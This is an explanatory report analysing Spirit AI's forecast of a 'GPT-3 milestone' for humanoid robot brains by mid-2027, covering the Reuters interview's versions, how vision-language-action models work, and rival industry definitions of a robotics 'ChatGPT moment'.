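# Spirit AI's forecast of a humanoid robot brain breakthrough by mid-2027

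## What exactly did Spirit AI predict, and who said it?

In a September 2026 interview with the news agency Reuters, Gao Yang, co-founder and chief scientist of the Chinese robotics company Spirit AI, forecast that the software controlling humanoid robots would reach a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Gao described the robot equivalent as a machine that a person can instruct in ordinary speech and that will then make a sensible attempt at the job. He expected factories to use robots first, then shops and other service businesses, and finally homes. Other outlets reprinted the Reuters story, including AsiaOne as *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026).

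A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body and arms, on legs or wheels. They are still rare. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's output, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. China produced 556,000 industrial robots that year.

Embodied AI perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot's body, which need not look human. Han Fengtao, Spirit AI's other founder, said in the KrASIA interview *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful* that "humanoid" describes a robot's form, while embodied intelligence refers to what the model can do. He gave the example of a laundry, where nobody cares about the machine's shape as long as it folds the clothes.

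The industry calls the software that decides what a robot does its "brain", as distinct from its motors, joints and sensors. Chinese robot makers often also speak of a "cerebellum", the software behind balance and gait, named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. One speaker uses the term in *2026世界机器人大会 专题* (吴, 路 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's coverage of that August's World Robot Conference. The distinction between brain and cerebellum helps explain how a robot can do a backflip on command and still fail at an unfamiliar chore.

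### The company and its interest in the forecast

Han and Gao started Spirit AI (Qianxun Intelligence in Chinese) around the turn of 2024. Caixin's *China's Spirit AI Valued at Over 10 Billion Yuan* (2026) dates the founding to January of that year. Han had been chief technology officer of the industrial robot maker Rokae Robotics, where he led the delivery of more than 20,000 machines, according to ION Analytics' *Vitalbridge sees Spirit AI's up-round as vindication of China early-stage AI pivot*. In June 2023, while still at Rokae, he published a 10,000-word essay blaming weak robot sales on the robots' lack of intelligence and proposing large AI models as the solution.

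Gao earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In a KrASIA interview, *Entrepreneurship is like "playing a game," says Spirit AI co-founder Gao Yang*, he said that he had not believed in what OpenAI was doing until GPT-3.5 came out, and that ChatGPT made him want to start a robotics company. This may help explain why he compares progress in robotics to GPT models.

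The company now has about 300 staff and has raised more than $670 million. ION Analytics put its valuation at 250 million yuan in the 2024 seed round and 3 billion in a 2025 round led by the retailer JD.com. By February 2026 the valuation had passed 10 billion. The company then raised 1 billion yuan in April, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robotics Startup Spirit AI Raises $145 Million* (2026), and 1.5 billion in June, according to Internet Info Agency's *Qianxun Intelligence Secures $2.1B Series A+ Funding* (2026), whose headline overstates the sum about tenfold. In September Reuters gave the valuation as 20 billion yuan, or $2.9 billion, which is eighty times the seed figure. Much of the rise is sector-wide, however. Two competitors, X Square Robot and AI² Robotics, both announced valuations above 20 billion yuan on the same day in June, according to Gasgoo's *Who Was First?* (2026).

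Spirit AI's main robot is the Moz1, a humanoid on a wheeled base with 26 degrees of freedom (independent axes of movement). Reuters reported that "tens" of them were at work at the battery maker CATL and at JD.com, and noted that JD.com is also an investor in Spirit AI. CATL is an investor too, though Reuters did not mention this. In an October 2025 fundraising sheet, Spirit AI (2025) listed both companies among its notable investors and cited its work at CATL as evidence of commercial progress. Because both customers gain when Spirit AI's valuation rises, their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies with no stake in it would be.

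Spirit AI stands to benefit from a forecast like Gao's. It sells what it calls a "Universal Brain" for robots in a press release, Spirit AI (2026). Gao told Reuters that the brain was "the weakest link in the complete robotics stack", and that part is central to his company's business. The prospect of a breakthrough in about nine months also helps when raising money, which Spirit AI has done repeatedly. Gao declined to tell Reuters whether the company plans to list its shares.

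None of this makes the forecast wrong, but it gives more reason to doubt some parts than others. The fundraising sheet presented homes as the biggest opportunity, with 10 percent of them having an intelligent robot within 15 to 20 years, in a market of around 5 trillion dollars. A company making that pitch benefits from predicting an early breakthrough, but gains nothing obvious from predicting that robots will take a long time to reach homes. Judged by motive alone, the prediction of a slow arrival in homes therefore deserves somewhat more trust than the prediction of a breakthrough by mid-2027.

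### The interview, claim by claim

Gao spoke to Reuters at the company's Beijing offices on Thursday, 17 September 2026. The story appeared the next day in two versions that differ on the most important points. bdnews24 posted the early version, Reuters' *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* (2026), at 09:36 UTC. Less than four hours later, BNN Bloomberg had posted a rewritten version, *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), which AsiaOne also ran.

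| Claim | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 milestone | Paraphrase: "around mid-2027" | Gao's words: "by mid-2027" |
| Use in industry | Gao's words: the next one to two years | The same quotation |
| Simpler commercial service work | Gao's words: two years from now | The same quotation |
| Homes | Paraphrase: "at least eight years". Gao's words: "far harder than both" | Paraphrase: "much longer". The same quotation from Gao |
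| Reason for the wait | Paraphrase: a "data bottleneck" | None |

The wording of the milestone's date varies. Gao is quoted as saying "We anticipate reaching the GPT-3.0 milestone by mid-2027", which makes mid-2027 a deadline. The early version opens with a breakthrough "as soon as mid-2027", which makes it the earliest possible date, and later uses "around". If the milestone were reached in November 2027, the forecast would be wrong in Gao's wording but right in the early version's opening line.

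It is also unclear whether "we" means Spirit AI or the whole field. Reuters took it to mean the field, and the early version of its story referred to an "industry breakthrough". International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026), a retelling of the Reuters story, likewise describes the milestone as one for the robotics industry to reach. On that reading, a success at an American laboratory would count in Gao's favour even if his own robots lagged.

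Gao said that the next one to two years "mark the initial window for industrial applications", which means until September 2028 at the latest. He also predicted "robots deployed in commercial service settings doing simpler tasks" for about the same date. Taken literally, this second prediction had already begun to come true. In March 2026 Spirit AI agreed with JD.com to put Moz robots in stores as coffee makers, and in July it unveiled the Moz2, a robot for supermarkets, hotels and office buildings. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) described the Moz2 launch as the company's formal entry into those markets. Gao presumably meant routine use on some scale, rather than launches and pilot projects, but he gave no number of robots, so it will be hard to say in 2028 whether he was right.

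The reporting is also somewhat unclear about who was speaking. The later version credits its opening claim to "the head of a leading Chinese company", but the only person Reuters names or quotes is Gao, and Spirit AI's chief executive is Han. The early version's headline, which uses "founder", is more accurate.

The slip matters a little because a reader who takes "the head" to be the chief executive will attribute Gao's date to Han, who has a forecast of his own. Han told Bloomberg that robotics would have its ChatGPT moment within three years, according to AInauten's *China's Spirit AI bets on smarter robot brains*. That page is a short second-hand digest of the interview, so the wording may not be Han's. If the digest is accurate, the two founders do not contradict each other, because the industry uses "ChatGPT moment" for the point at which robot software becomes useful to many customers,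 and Gao predicted much less than that.

### Attempting a task and completing it

The versions differ most on what the robots will be able to do. The later version opens with humanoids that can "complete most general-purpose tasks from verbal instructions as soon as next year". That line seems to be based on a quotation from Gao a few paragraphs later, in which a person speaks to a robot and the robot will "execute a series of reasonable physical actions to attempt the task".

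Gao's sentence describes a robot that understands the request and does things that make sense, whereas Reuters' sentence is about results on most tasks. If a robot asked to clear a table rolls up to it, picks up a plate, turns towards the sink and drops the plate halfway, it has attempted the task with reasonable actions but failed to complete it.

Reuters reported a 90 percent success rate for Spirit AI's robots on simple tasks in structured living-room environments. If a longer chore combined ten such tasks, and each succeeded independently 90 percent of the time with no second tries, the robot would finish the whole chore about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish three chores out of four, it would need to succeed at each task about 97 percent of the time. Second tries would help with some mistakes. As Han suggested to KrASIA, a robot that grabs the wrong tissue can try again. They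 would not help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as breaking a plate.

Gao has put the two levels of ability years apart. His KrASIA interview is undated, but the trade fairs it mentions place it in about August 2025. The interviewer brought up his prediction that robotics would reach a "GPT-3.5-like phase" in four years and asked what would define it. Gao answered that a person could ask a robot to do almost anything and it would succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time. That is very close to completing most general-purpose tasks, and four years from the interview is 2029. The opening line of the later version therefore gives a 2027 date for roughly what Gao had expected in 2029.

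Gao may have grown more optimistic in the year between the interviews. "Progress is extremely fast," he told Reuters. But he also said that robots still had trouble with fine movements, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and with tasks they had not seen before. Robots that struggle with unseen tasks are unlikely to complete most tasks within months, though they could well make a reasonable attempt at many. Gao's quoted forecast is therefore the better version, and the one he should be judged by.

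Most retellings have kept the stronger verb, "complete". International Business Times used it too, although it softened "most" tasks to "a broad range" and said the breakthrough would "potentially" allow this. It then quoted Gao's own, weaker sentence without noting the difference.

### Where the eight years come from

Neither Reuters version quotes Gao on the eight years. The figure appears only in the opening sentence of *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, where Reuters wrote that the move into households "could take at least eight years" because of a "data bottleneck" in building the models. Reuters attributed that sentence to the firm, not to any person in it. Gao talked at some length about how Spirit AI collects its training data, but neither version quotes him saying that a shortage of data is the reason homes must wait.

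*"Mozak" robota mogao bi 2027. doživjeti proboj* (Vlahović, 2026), an article in a Croatian newspaper, attributed both the eight-year figure and the lack of data to the company's head, again in paraphrase. This appears to be a translation of the early Reuters text that replaced the company with a person, and it adds no evidence that Gao used those words.

By the afternoon, Reuters had replaced the eight-year figure with "much longer" and added a passage on the risk of robots going rogue. The later version carries no correction notice, and editors cut figures for many reasons, so the change isn't evidence that the figure was a mistake. Most likely someone at Spirit AI, probably Gao, gave Reuters a figure of about eight years.

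"At least eight years" from September 2026 means 2034 or later, but Reuters did not specify whether the first useful household robot would arrive then or such robots would become common then. Reuters also put "could" before the estimate, so it is unclear how firmly the speaker held to it. In the words Reuters quoted directly, Gao ranked homes as "far harder" than factories and shops and gave no year for them.

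## How does a robot brain turn a spoken instruction into movement?

Spirit AI's published robot brain is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. In his 2025 interview with KrASIA, Gao gave the example of telling a robot to "Put the phone in the drawer." The robot must pick up the phone, open the drawer, put the phone inside and close the drawer, although the instruction mentions only the result.

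### From camera images to joint commands

Speech recognition software first turns the spoken sentence into text. The VLA then runs in a loop, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail for a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Up to four cameras supply images: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. Each can also supply earlier frames, taken a second apart, which help when the arm blocks the view of the phone. The model also receives the text and the robot's current joint positions.

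A vision-language model, which has learned from the internet how pictures relate to text, converts these inputs into lists of numbers. Physical Intelligence uses Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). Each input affects how the model represents the others, so the word "phone" becomes linked to the part of the image showing the phone.

A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses those internal numbers to produce an action chunk, which is a list of the next 50 commands for the arms and grippers. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. An ordinary motor controller then pushes each joint towards its commanded position.

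The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before switching to a new chunk based on fresh images. Reaching for the phone might take two seconds, or about four to seven passes through the loop. If someone nudges the phone during the reach, the robot can use the next chunk to adjust to the phone's new position.

Chunks are useful because large networks are slow. At 50 commands a second, the robot needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, but the open VLA in Ai2's *MolmoAct 2* (2026) takes about 180 milliseconds per call, long enough for nine commands. Chunks also keep movements consistent. Suppose a mug stands in front of the phone and the hand could pass it on either side. A model that chose again every 20 milliseconds might start left, switch to the right and hit the mug. With a chunk, the hand keeps to one side until the chunk ends.

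However, the robot can't react to anything new during a chunk. MolmoAct 2 plans 10 to 30 moves and executes them all before processing another image. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, lists this and the need for extra training on unfamiliar robots as the model's two main weaknesses. π0.7 reduces the problem by discarding the end of each chunk. It also computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving, and its training included simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that one chunk runs smoothly into the next.

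### Action tokens and flow matching

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The older way to make such a model control a robot is to treat movements as extra vocabulary, as Google DeepMind did with its RT-2 model in 2023. Engineers divide the range of each joint into numbered intervals, and the model predicts the numbers one after another.

This makes training fairly stable, because the model learns movements the same way it learned text. But generating movements this way is slow. Two six-joint arms, each with a gripper, need 14 numbers per command, so a chunk of 50 commands contains 700 numbers. If each number were a token, the network would have to run 700 times to produce one second of movement. Physical Intelligence's FAST method reduces the number of tokens by compressing the whole chunk, much as JPEG compresses a photograph, but the model still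 has to produce the remaining tokens one at a time.

Flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators, produces all the numbers in a chunk together. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a smooth movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built an early VLA on this principle. During training, the network sees a human demonstration blended with noise and learns which way to move the blend to recover the demonstration. The training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

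L(θ) = E[ ‖ v(X, o, τ; θ) − (A − ε) ‖² ], where X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

- A is the chunk of commands from the demonstration.
- ε is a chunk of random noise of the same size.
- τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. At 0, X is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstration.
- o is the observation: images, words and joint positions.
- v is the network's output, and θ (theta) stands for its parameters.
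- A − ε is the correct answer, the direction from the noise to the demonstration.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared errors, and E is the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

To produce a movement, the robot's software starts with X as pure noise and repeatedly adds δv, where δ (delta) is the step size. With ten steps, as in π0, δ is 0.1. Take a single joint whose noise value is −0.5 and whose correct value is 0.7. The direction is 1.2, so each step adds 0.12, and after ten steps the joint is at 0.7. In practice the network can only estimate the direction, and it improves the estimate as X becomes less noisy. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, which is the wrong sign for their own sampling rule: it would push the numbers away from the demonstration.)

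The random start lets the model learn from demonstrations that differ. If half the operators reached round the left of the mug and half round the right, a network that predicted the average would send the hand into the mug. With flow matching, some noise samples lead to the left route and others to the right. Action tokens can also represent both routes by giving each a probability, so the main advantages of flow matching over them are speed and precision.

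The action expert must run once for each step in turning noise into movement, which adds computation. π0.7 has cut the number of steps to five, and the large vision-language model doesn't need to run again at each one. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise, on the reasoning that the next half-second usually resembles the last.

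Many recent models use both methods. In π0.7, the vision-language model learns to predict FAST tokens while the action expert learns by flow matching. The training software stops the action expert's errors from altering the vision-language model, which protects what that model learned from the internet. *DM0* (2026) also trains on tokens and continuous movements together.

### When the robot reasons in words

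A model that only maps images to movements can lose its place in a long chore. For example, an image of a robot holding a phone next to a shut drawer doesn't show whether the robot has just begun or has already put the phone in and taken it out again. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a single model that sometimes writes text for its own later use. Gao, the paper's corresponding author, told KrASIA that Spirit AI had built the work into its production models.

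At each pass, OneTwoVLA first outputs a marker for either reasoning or action. After a reasoning marker, it writes a short four-part text covering where the relevant objects are, the plan, what the robot has done so far and what comes next. After an action marker, it uses flow matching to produce an action chunk, guided by the latest text. Lin and colleagues did not test the phone chore, but in their format it would go roughly like this.

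1. The robot receives the instruction and there is no text yet, so the model reasons. It notes that the phone is on the left of the table and the drawer is shut, lists the four steps and sets the next one as picking up the phone.
2. The text is now up to date, so the model switches to action. It produces chunk after chunk while the hand reaches out and closes on the phone.
3. Once the phone is in the gripper, the text is out of date. The model records the first step as done and sets the next one as opening the drawer.
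4. If the phone slips, the model reasons again and plans another attempt with a firmer grip. In the paper's experiments it did this with an oil bottle.
5. When the drawer is shut with the phone inside, the model writes that the task is finished and the loop stops.

The model learns from labelled demonstrations when to switch between acting and reasoning. The researchers marked the moments when a subtask ended, a mistake occurred or a person spoke, and attached suitable text to them. They chose these moments using hand-written rules and suggest that reinforcement learning might find better ones. The robot stands still for two to three seconds whenever it reasons. In the phone chore, it would reason once before each step and once at the end, five times in all, so it would wait 10 to 15 seconds in total.

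The reasoning seems to be worth the delay. On three kitchen and bar tasks, such as cooking tomatoes and eggs, OneTwoVLA succeeded 87 percent of the time, 30 percentage points more than π0, which was trained on the same demonstrations. π0 sometimes got stuck at the start or repeatedly picked up the beef. The researchers ran 20 trials per task in their own laboratory, with objects starting within a 10-centimetre square, so the results are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in an ordinary home.

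Another experiment is more relevant to a robot that must find an unfamiliar phone. The researchers asked OneTwoVLA for one object among several, in rooms that were not in its training data. It picked the right one in 8 percent of trials. After they added 16,000 computer-generated images with matching instructions and reasoning to the training data, it succeeded in 73 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from pictures and text rather than more robot movements.

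### What each stage of training adds

Training a VLA begins with broad pretraining. Its vision-language model first learns from internet images and text what things like phones and drawers look like. The whole VLA then learns from recordings of many robots doing many tasks. For π0, those recordings included over 10,000 hours from seven types of robot doing 68 tasks. Spirit AI has relied more on internet video of people moving. After pretraining, a model can follow simple commands, but often clumsily.

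Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of careful demonstrations, which people usually record by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). This teaches the model how a particular gripper should hold a phone and how hard to pull a drawer. Black and colleagues argue that a model needs both stages. A model trained only on polished demonstrations sees few mistakes, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. Rougher data teaches recovery but also inefficient habits.

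In reinforcement learning, the robot practises by itself, and training favours the actions that led to success. The robot can then become faster than its human teachers and learn from errors they would never make, such as closing a drawer on its own fingers. Physical Intelligence applied this to a VLA in *π∗0.6* (2025). Flow matching complicates the method because many reinforcement learning algorithms require the probability of each action, which a flow model doesn't provide directly. *πRL* (2025) is one attempt to adapt reinforcement learning to flow models.

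Practice used to produce a specialist version of a model for each task, such as folding laundry or making espresso. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence added the specialists' recordings, along with failed attempts, to the training data of a single general model. Each recording was labeled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its software prompts the model for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that the general model roughly matched the specialists and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. It did worse when trained without the labels or without the robots' own recordings. This matters for Gao's forecast because a robot that will attempt any chore needs the skills of many specialists in one model.

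### What is public about Spirit AI's models

Spirit AI released its Spirit v1.5 model in January 2026. *Spirit-v1.5* (2026), the company's guide to the code, shows a design much like π0's. The vision-language model is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The action module is a diffusion transformer that, like π0's, refines noise into movement, and it produces chunks of 60 commands by default. Anyone can download the general model and a version fine-tuned to put objects into a box.

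Han told China Daily (2026) that combining perception, reasoning and action in one system reduces the errors that arise when they are separate modules. However, the code guide describes a model that takes in images and text and outputs only action chunks. It doesn't mention OneTwoVLA's written reasoning, so the public model may lack a feature that Gao said was in the company's production software. Gao also told KrASIA that a proprietary "temporal modulation system" lets a robot vary its speed within a task, for example to flick a shirt flat while folding it.

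Outsiders can inspect the older model but not Spirit v1.6, which followed in June and is closer to Gao's 2027 milestone. Spirit AI did not disclose the newer model's architecture or the computing power used to train it, according to gentic.news. In July the company showed it carrying out a connected series of steps without help, Gasgoo reported, but viewers can't tell from a demonstration whether one network did all the planning.

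### A planner on top of a controller

The main alternative to a single model is a layered design, in which a large language model breaks the chore into steps and separate software carries them out. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, one model plans and a VLA moves the robot. This lets engineers use the most capable language model available and replace it when a better one appears. They can also read the plan, which makes failures easier to trace.

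Gao told KrASIA in 2025 that he thought layered designs would be phased out. They were useful in the short term, he said, but they needed manual adjustment for every new task, whereas an end-to-end model (a single network that runs from images to movements) just needed more data. Lin and colleagues, in Gao's own group, had tested a layered system with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, and its success rate was 24 percentage points lower than OneTwoVLA's. The planner sometimes gave instructions the robot could not carry out, such as adding green onion when there was none. It was also slow, and when the oil bottle slipped, the warning came only after the arm had reached the pouring position.

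The prediction has not come true so far. In September 2026, Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* reported that Stanford researchers had connected OpenAI's GPT-6 to the navigation, grasping and whole-body control software of a Unitree G1 humanoid. In November, language models that control robots by writing code took the top two places in a ranking combining several robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot model, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). These systems also weaken Gao's main objection, because the language model can write the adjustments for a new task itself.

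Language models are still a poor fit for the phone and the drawer. The best model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115, according to Playground. They also struggle with delicate handling. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which used a simulated G1, every model could walk the robot to a goal and most could play a tune on a toy piano. But they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into a washing machine.

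The two approaches have also begun to merge. A second network with the same architecture as π0.7 can turn "clean the kitchen" into a next step for it, such as "open the fridge door". A person can coach the robot aloud through an unfamiliar chore, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The recorded coaching then trains the second network to give the steps itself. The ACE-Brain Team's *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), from the Chinese company ACE Robotics, instead uses one 8-billion-parameter network to plan, act and check its own progress. Planning and movement still run at different speeds, which is a good reason to keep them partly separate, though Gao may be right about hand-tuned connections between layers.

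### World models

A VLA learns which movement usually follows a given scene, while a world model learns how the scene will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. For the phone chore, the world model might predict a short video of the drawer sliding open, and a connected action module would work out the movements that lead from each frame to the next. The case for this design is that the robot could predict an action's results and reject a bad one before trying it, and that the model can learn how drawers behave from ordinary video, which is plentiful, even when no robot appears in it.

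Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, told KrASIA in June 2026 that VLAs lacked a structured understanding of the physical world, and that a world model must understand, generate and predict. His company's Kairos 3.0 began as a video generator and now controls robots directly. Wang sells world models, so his view warrants the same caution as Gao's. But other developers are trying the idea too. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0*, a release of a widely used open robotics toolkit, added three models that predict the future before acting.

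Gao was less enthusiastic about world models in 2025, calling them expensive to train and not yet critical, but he expected them to become indispensable, especially for reinforcement learning. Results since then support much of this. π0.7 can use a world model to generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the hand already on the drawer handle. The software updates the image every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes. These images helped the robot follow unusually worded instructions, but the model that generates them started from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, nearly three times the size of the VLA it assists.

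Some versions need less computation. *FLARE* (2025) trains a VLA to predict a compact numerical summary of a future camera image instead of the image itself. NVIDIA has used a world model only during training, to generate examples of actions that its human operators had never recorded. Its GR00T N1.5 model then had some success with 12 new kinds of action, while the previous version had mostly repeated actions it had already learned.

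No test has yet settled whether world models will replace VLAs or remain an addition to them. Spirit v1.6 finished ahead of two Nvidia systems, including the world model DreamZero, in a June ranking reported by The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Because v1.6's architecture is undisclosed, the result can't count as evidence for either design.

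## What would a robot at GPT-3's level be able to do?

GPT-3 could attempt almost any written task without special training, but it got many of them wrong. A robot at the same level would attempt chores it had never practised and fail at many of them. Most robot executives mean a more capable machine than this when they talk about a ChatGPT moment.

### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text to predict the next token. About 60 percent of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its kind, as Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

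Before GPT-3, engineers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples of each task they wanted it to do. With GPT-3, the researchers put between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt and didn't change the model's parameters. To have it correct grammar, they wrote a few pairs of bad and good sentences followed by a new bad sentence, and the model continued the pattern.

GPT-3's results were very uneven. It scored 71 percent on a set of trivia questions, ahead of models fine-tuned for the purpose. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time and five-digit numbers about 10 percent of the time. It did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Brown and colleagues noted that a model trained only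 on text has no experience of the physical world.

The examples in the prompt often made a large difference. In one test, the model had to remove stray punctuation from the middle of words. It succeeded 67 percent of the time with examples and 8 percent with only an instruction.

### ChatGPT came later

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3. OpenAI made it by further training a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series on human conversations and rankings (OpenAI, 2022). Reports on Gao's forecast confuse GPT-3 with ChatGPT. The early Reuters version, *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, said GPT-3.0 "powered ChatGPT", and the headline of the later version, which BNN Bloomberg ran, used the phrase "ChatGPT-style breakthrough".

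The difference matters because GPT-3 was not very good at doing what people asked. It continued text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always what the person asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, addressed this by hiring 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then training GPT-3 further on the results. Raters preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to the original 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

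Gao's forecast therefore fits the GPT-3 label rather loosely. He described a robot that hears a request in ordinary speech and does something sensible without being given examples, which is closer to InstructGPT than to GPT-3. The forecast matches GPT-3 only in its modest standard of success, which is that the robot attempts the task.

### The same abilities in a robot

GPT-3's main advance was that it could take on new tasks without new training. A robot that needs a few hundred demonstrations and a round of fine-tuning before it can clear a table has not reached that level. In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said his own robots must be retrained for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*).

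A robot at GPT-3's level would do a task from the request alone, or from a few examples given on the spot. For example, its owner might show it twice where the plates go. Like GPT-3, it would do this without changing its model's parameters. 王 (2026), in *银河通用王鹤：中国人形机器人出货量占全球80%以上，2028年将迎行业“ChatGPT时刻”*, reported that the Beijing company Galbot has a method in which a customer films people doing a job and the software trains the robot's model further on the film. This is much less work than teleoperation and may be just as useful to the customer, but it still requires retraining the model.

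Plain-language instructions are harder for a robot to follow than they look because people leave so much out. People who say "clear the table" don't usually add that the phone should stay dry or that one guest hasn't finished eating. One early fault OpenAI listed for ChatGPT was that it usually guessed what a user meant instead of asking. A robot that did the same might throw away the guest's food.

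A robot at GPT-3's level would also be unreliable, and probably as uneven across tasks as GPT-3 was. Judging by GPT-3's arithmetic scores, a robot with a 60 percent overall success rate might stack plates perfectly but drop nine wine glasses out of ten, rather than succeed at every chore a bit more than half the time. The owner would have to find out which chores it could do reliably.

### Four forecasters and one dirty table

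Suppose a robot rolls into a kitchen it has never seen. Four people have just eaten, and the table holds a dozen things, including plates, glasses, a half-full bowl of soup and a phone. Someone says, "Clear the table."

Whether the robot has reached the milestone depends on whose definition you use. Gao gave one to Reuters in 2026 and a stricter one to KrASIA a year earlier, for what he called a GPT-3.5-like phase. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) reports the definition Wang Xingxing gave at a Shanghai forum. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* gives a fuller version of it, a later definition of his, and one from Wang He, Galbot's founder. The last entry comes from Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, quoted in 钛媒体's *The 'deployment era inaugural year' of embodied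 intelligence has arrived* (2026).

| Who and when | Stage | Standard | What the robot must do here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang, 2026 | GPT-3 milestone | Reasonable actions that attempt the task | Carry dishes towards the sink, even if it breaks a glass and stops halfway |
| Gao Yang, 2025 | GPT-3.5-like phase | Almost any request, with 70 to 80 percent success | Finish the table at least seven times in ten |
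| Wang Xingxing, 2025 | ChatGPT moment | 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar scenes | Do four chores in five, in four strange kitchens out of five |
| Wang Xingxing, 2026 | ChatGPT moment | About 80 percent of tasks in a home it has never seen | Do four chores in five in this kitchen |
| Wang He, 2026 | ChatGPT moment | 70 to 80 percent of everyday tasks, with no bespoke training | Do at least seven ordinary chores in ten, probably including this one |
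| Yao Maoqing, 2026 | GPT-3 moment | None given | Impossible to say |

Because Gao's 2026 definition requires only a reasonable attempt, a robot could meet it in mid-2027 and still fail every other test in the table for years. A robot that wiped the floor, or put the phone in the sink with the plates, would not meet it. But somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and Gao didn't say how many different chores the robot must be able to attempt.

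Gao's 2025 definition is far harder to meet. If the robot gets one try at each of the twelve items, it has to succeed with each about 97 percent of the time to clear the whole table seven times in ten. Gao also included errands such as fetching a water bottle from outside the house, which add doors and perhaps stairs.

Wang Xingxing's double target, 80 percent success in 80 percent of homes, is easier to meet than it sounds. A robot could fail at everything in one home out of five and still meet it, with an overall success rate as low as 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Accounts of his August 2026 speech mention only the first 80 percent and apply it to any unfamiliar home, which makes the newer version stricter.

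The phrase "80 percent of tasks" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the robot succeeds at each chore 80 percent of the time, or that it always succeeds at 80 percent of chores and always fails at the rest. Under the second reading, a robot that can never clear a table could still pass.

The Next Web asked whether the two Wangs' similar percentages reflect a real consensus among engineers or a phrase that has become a talking point. The second seems more likely. In these accounts, neither man lists the tasks behind his percentage, and without that list the difference between 70 and 80 percent means little.

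Wang He also uses the GPT labels differently from Gao. He told reporters that robot models in August 2026 were at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and would reach somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 2028. On that scale, they would reach GPT-3's level between those two dates, which is compatible with Gao's date. The two forecasts may therefore be nearly the same, although they look a year or more apart in the headlines.

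AgiBot's figure is the least useful. Yao said the company's progress towards an embodied GPT-3 had risen from 5 percent to 10 percent over roughly the previous year, and he thought 20 to 30 percent possible by the end of 2026. The headline in 钛媒体 gave the figure as 30 percent. Yao didn't define 100 percent, but he said robots mostly imitated demonstrations in a single setting and could not yet plan long tasks and adapt as they went. He compared this with language models in 2017 and 2018, before the 2019 release of GPT-2, which Wang He used as his comparison.

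China Daily (2026) described a ChatGPT moment in terms of public impact rather than success rates, as a breakthrough that brings a technology out of niche circles into public awareness and lets ordinary people feel its practical value. Robots have arguably achieved the public awareness already. Unitree became a household name in China overnight in 2025, when its humanoids danced on the state broadcaster's Spring Festival gala, but they didn't have to do practical tasks such as clearing a table.

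### Does the comparison mislead?

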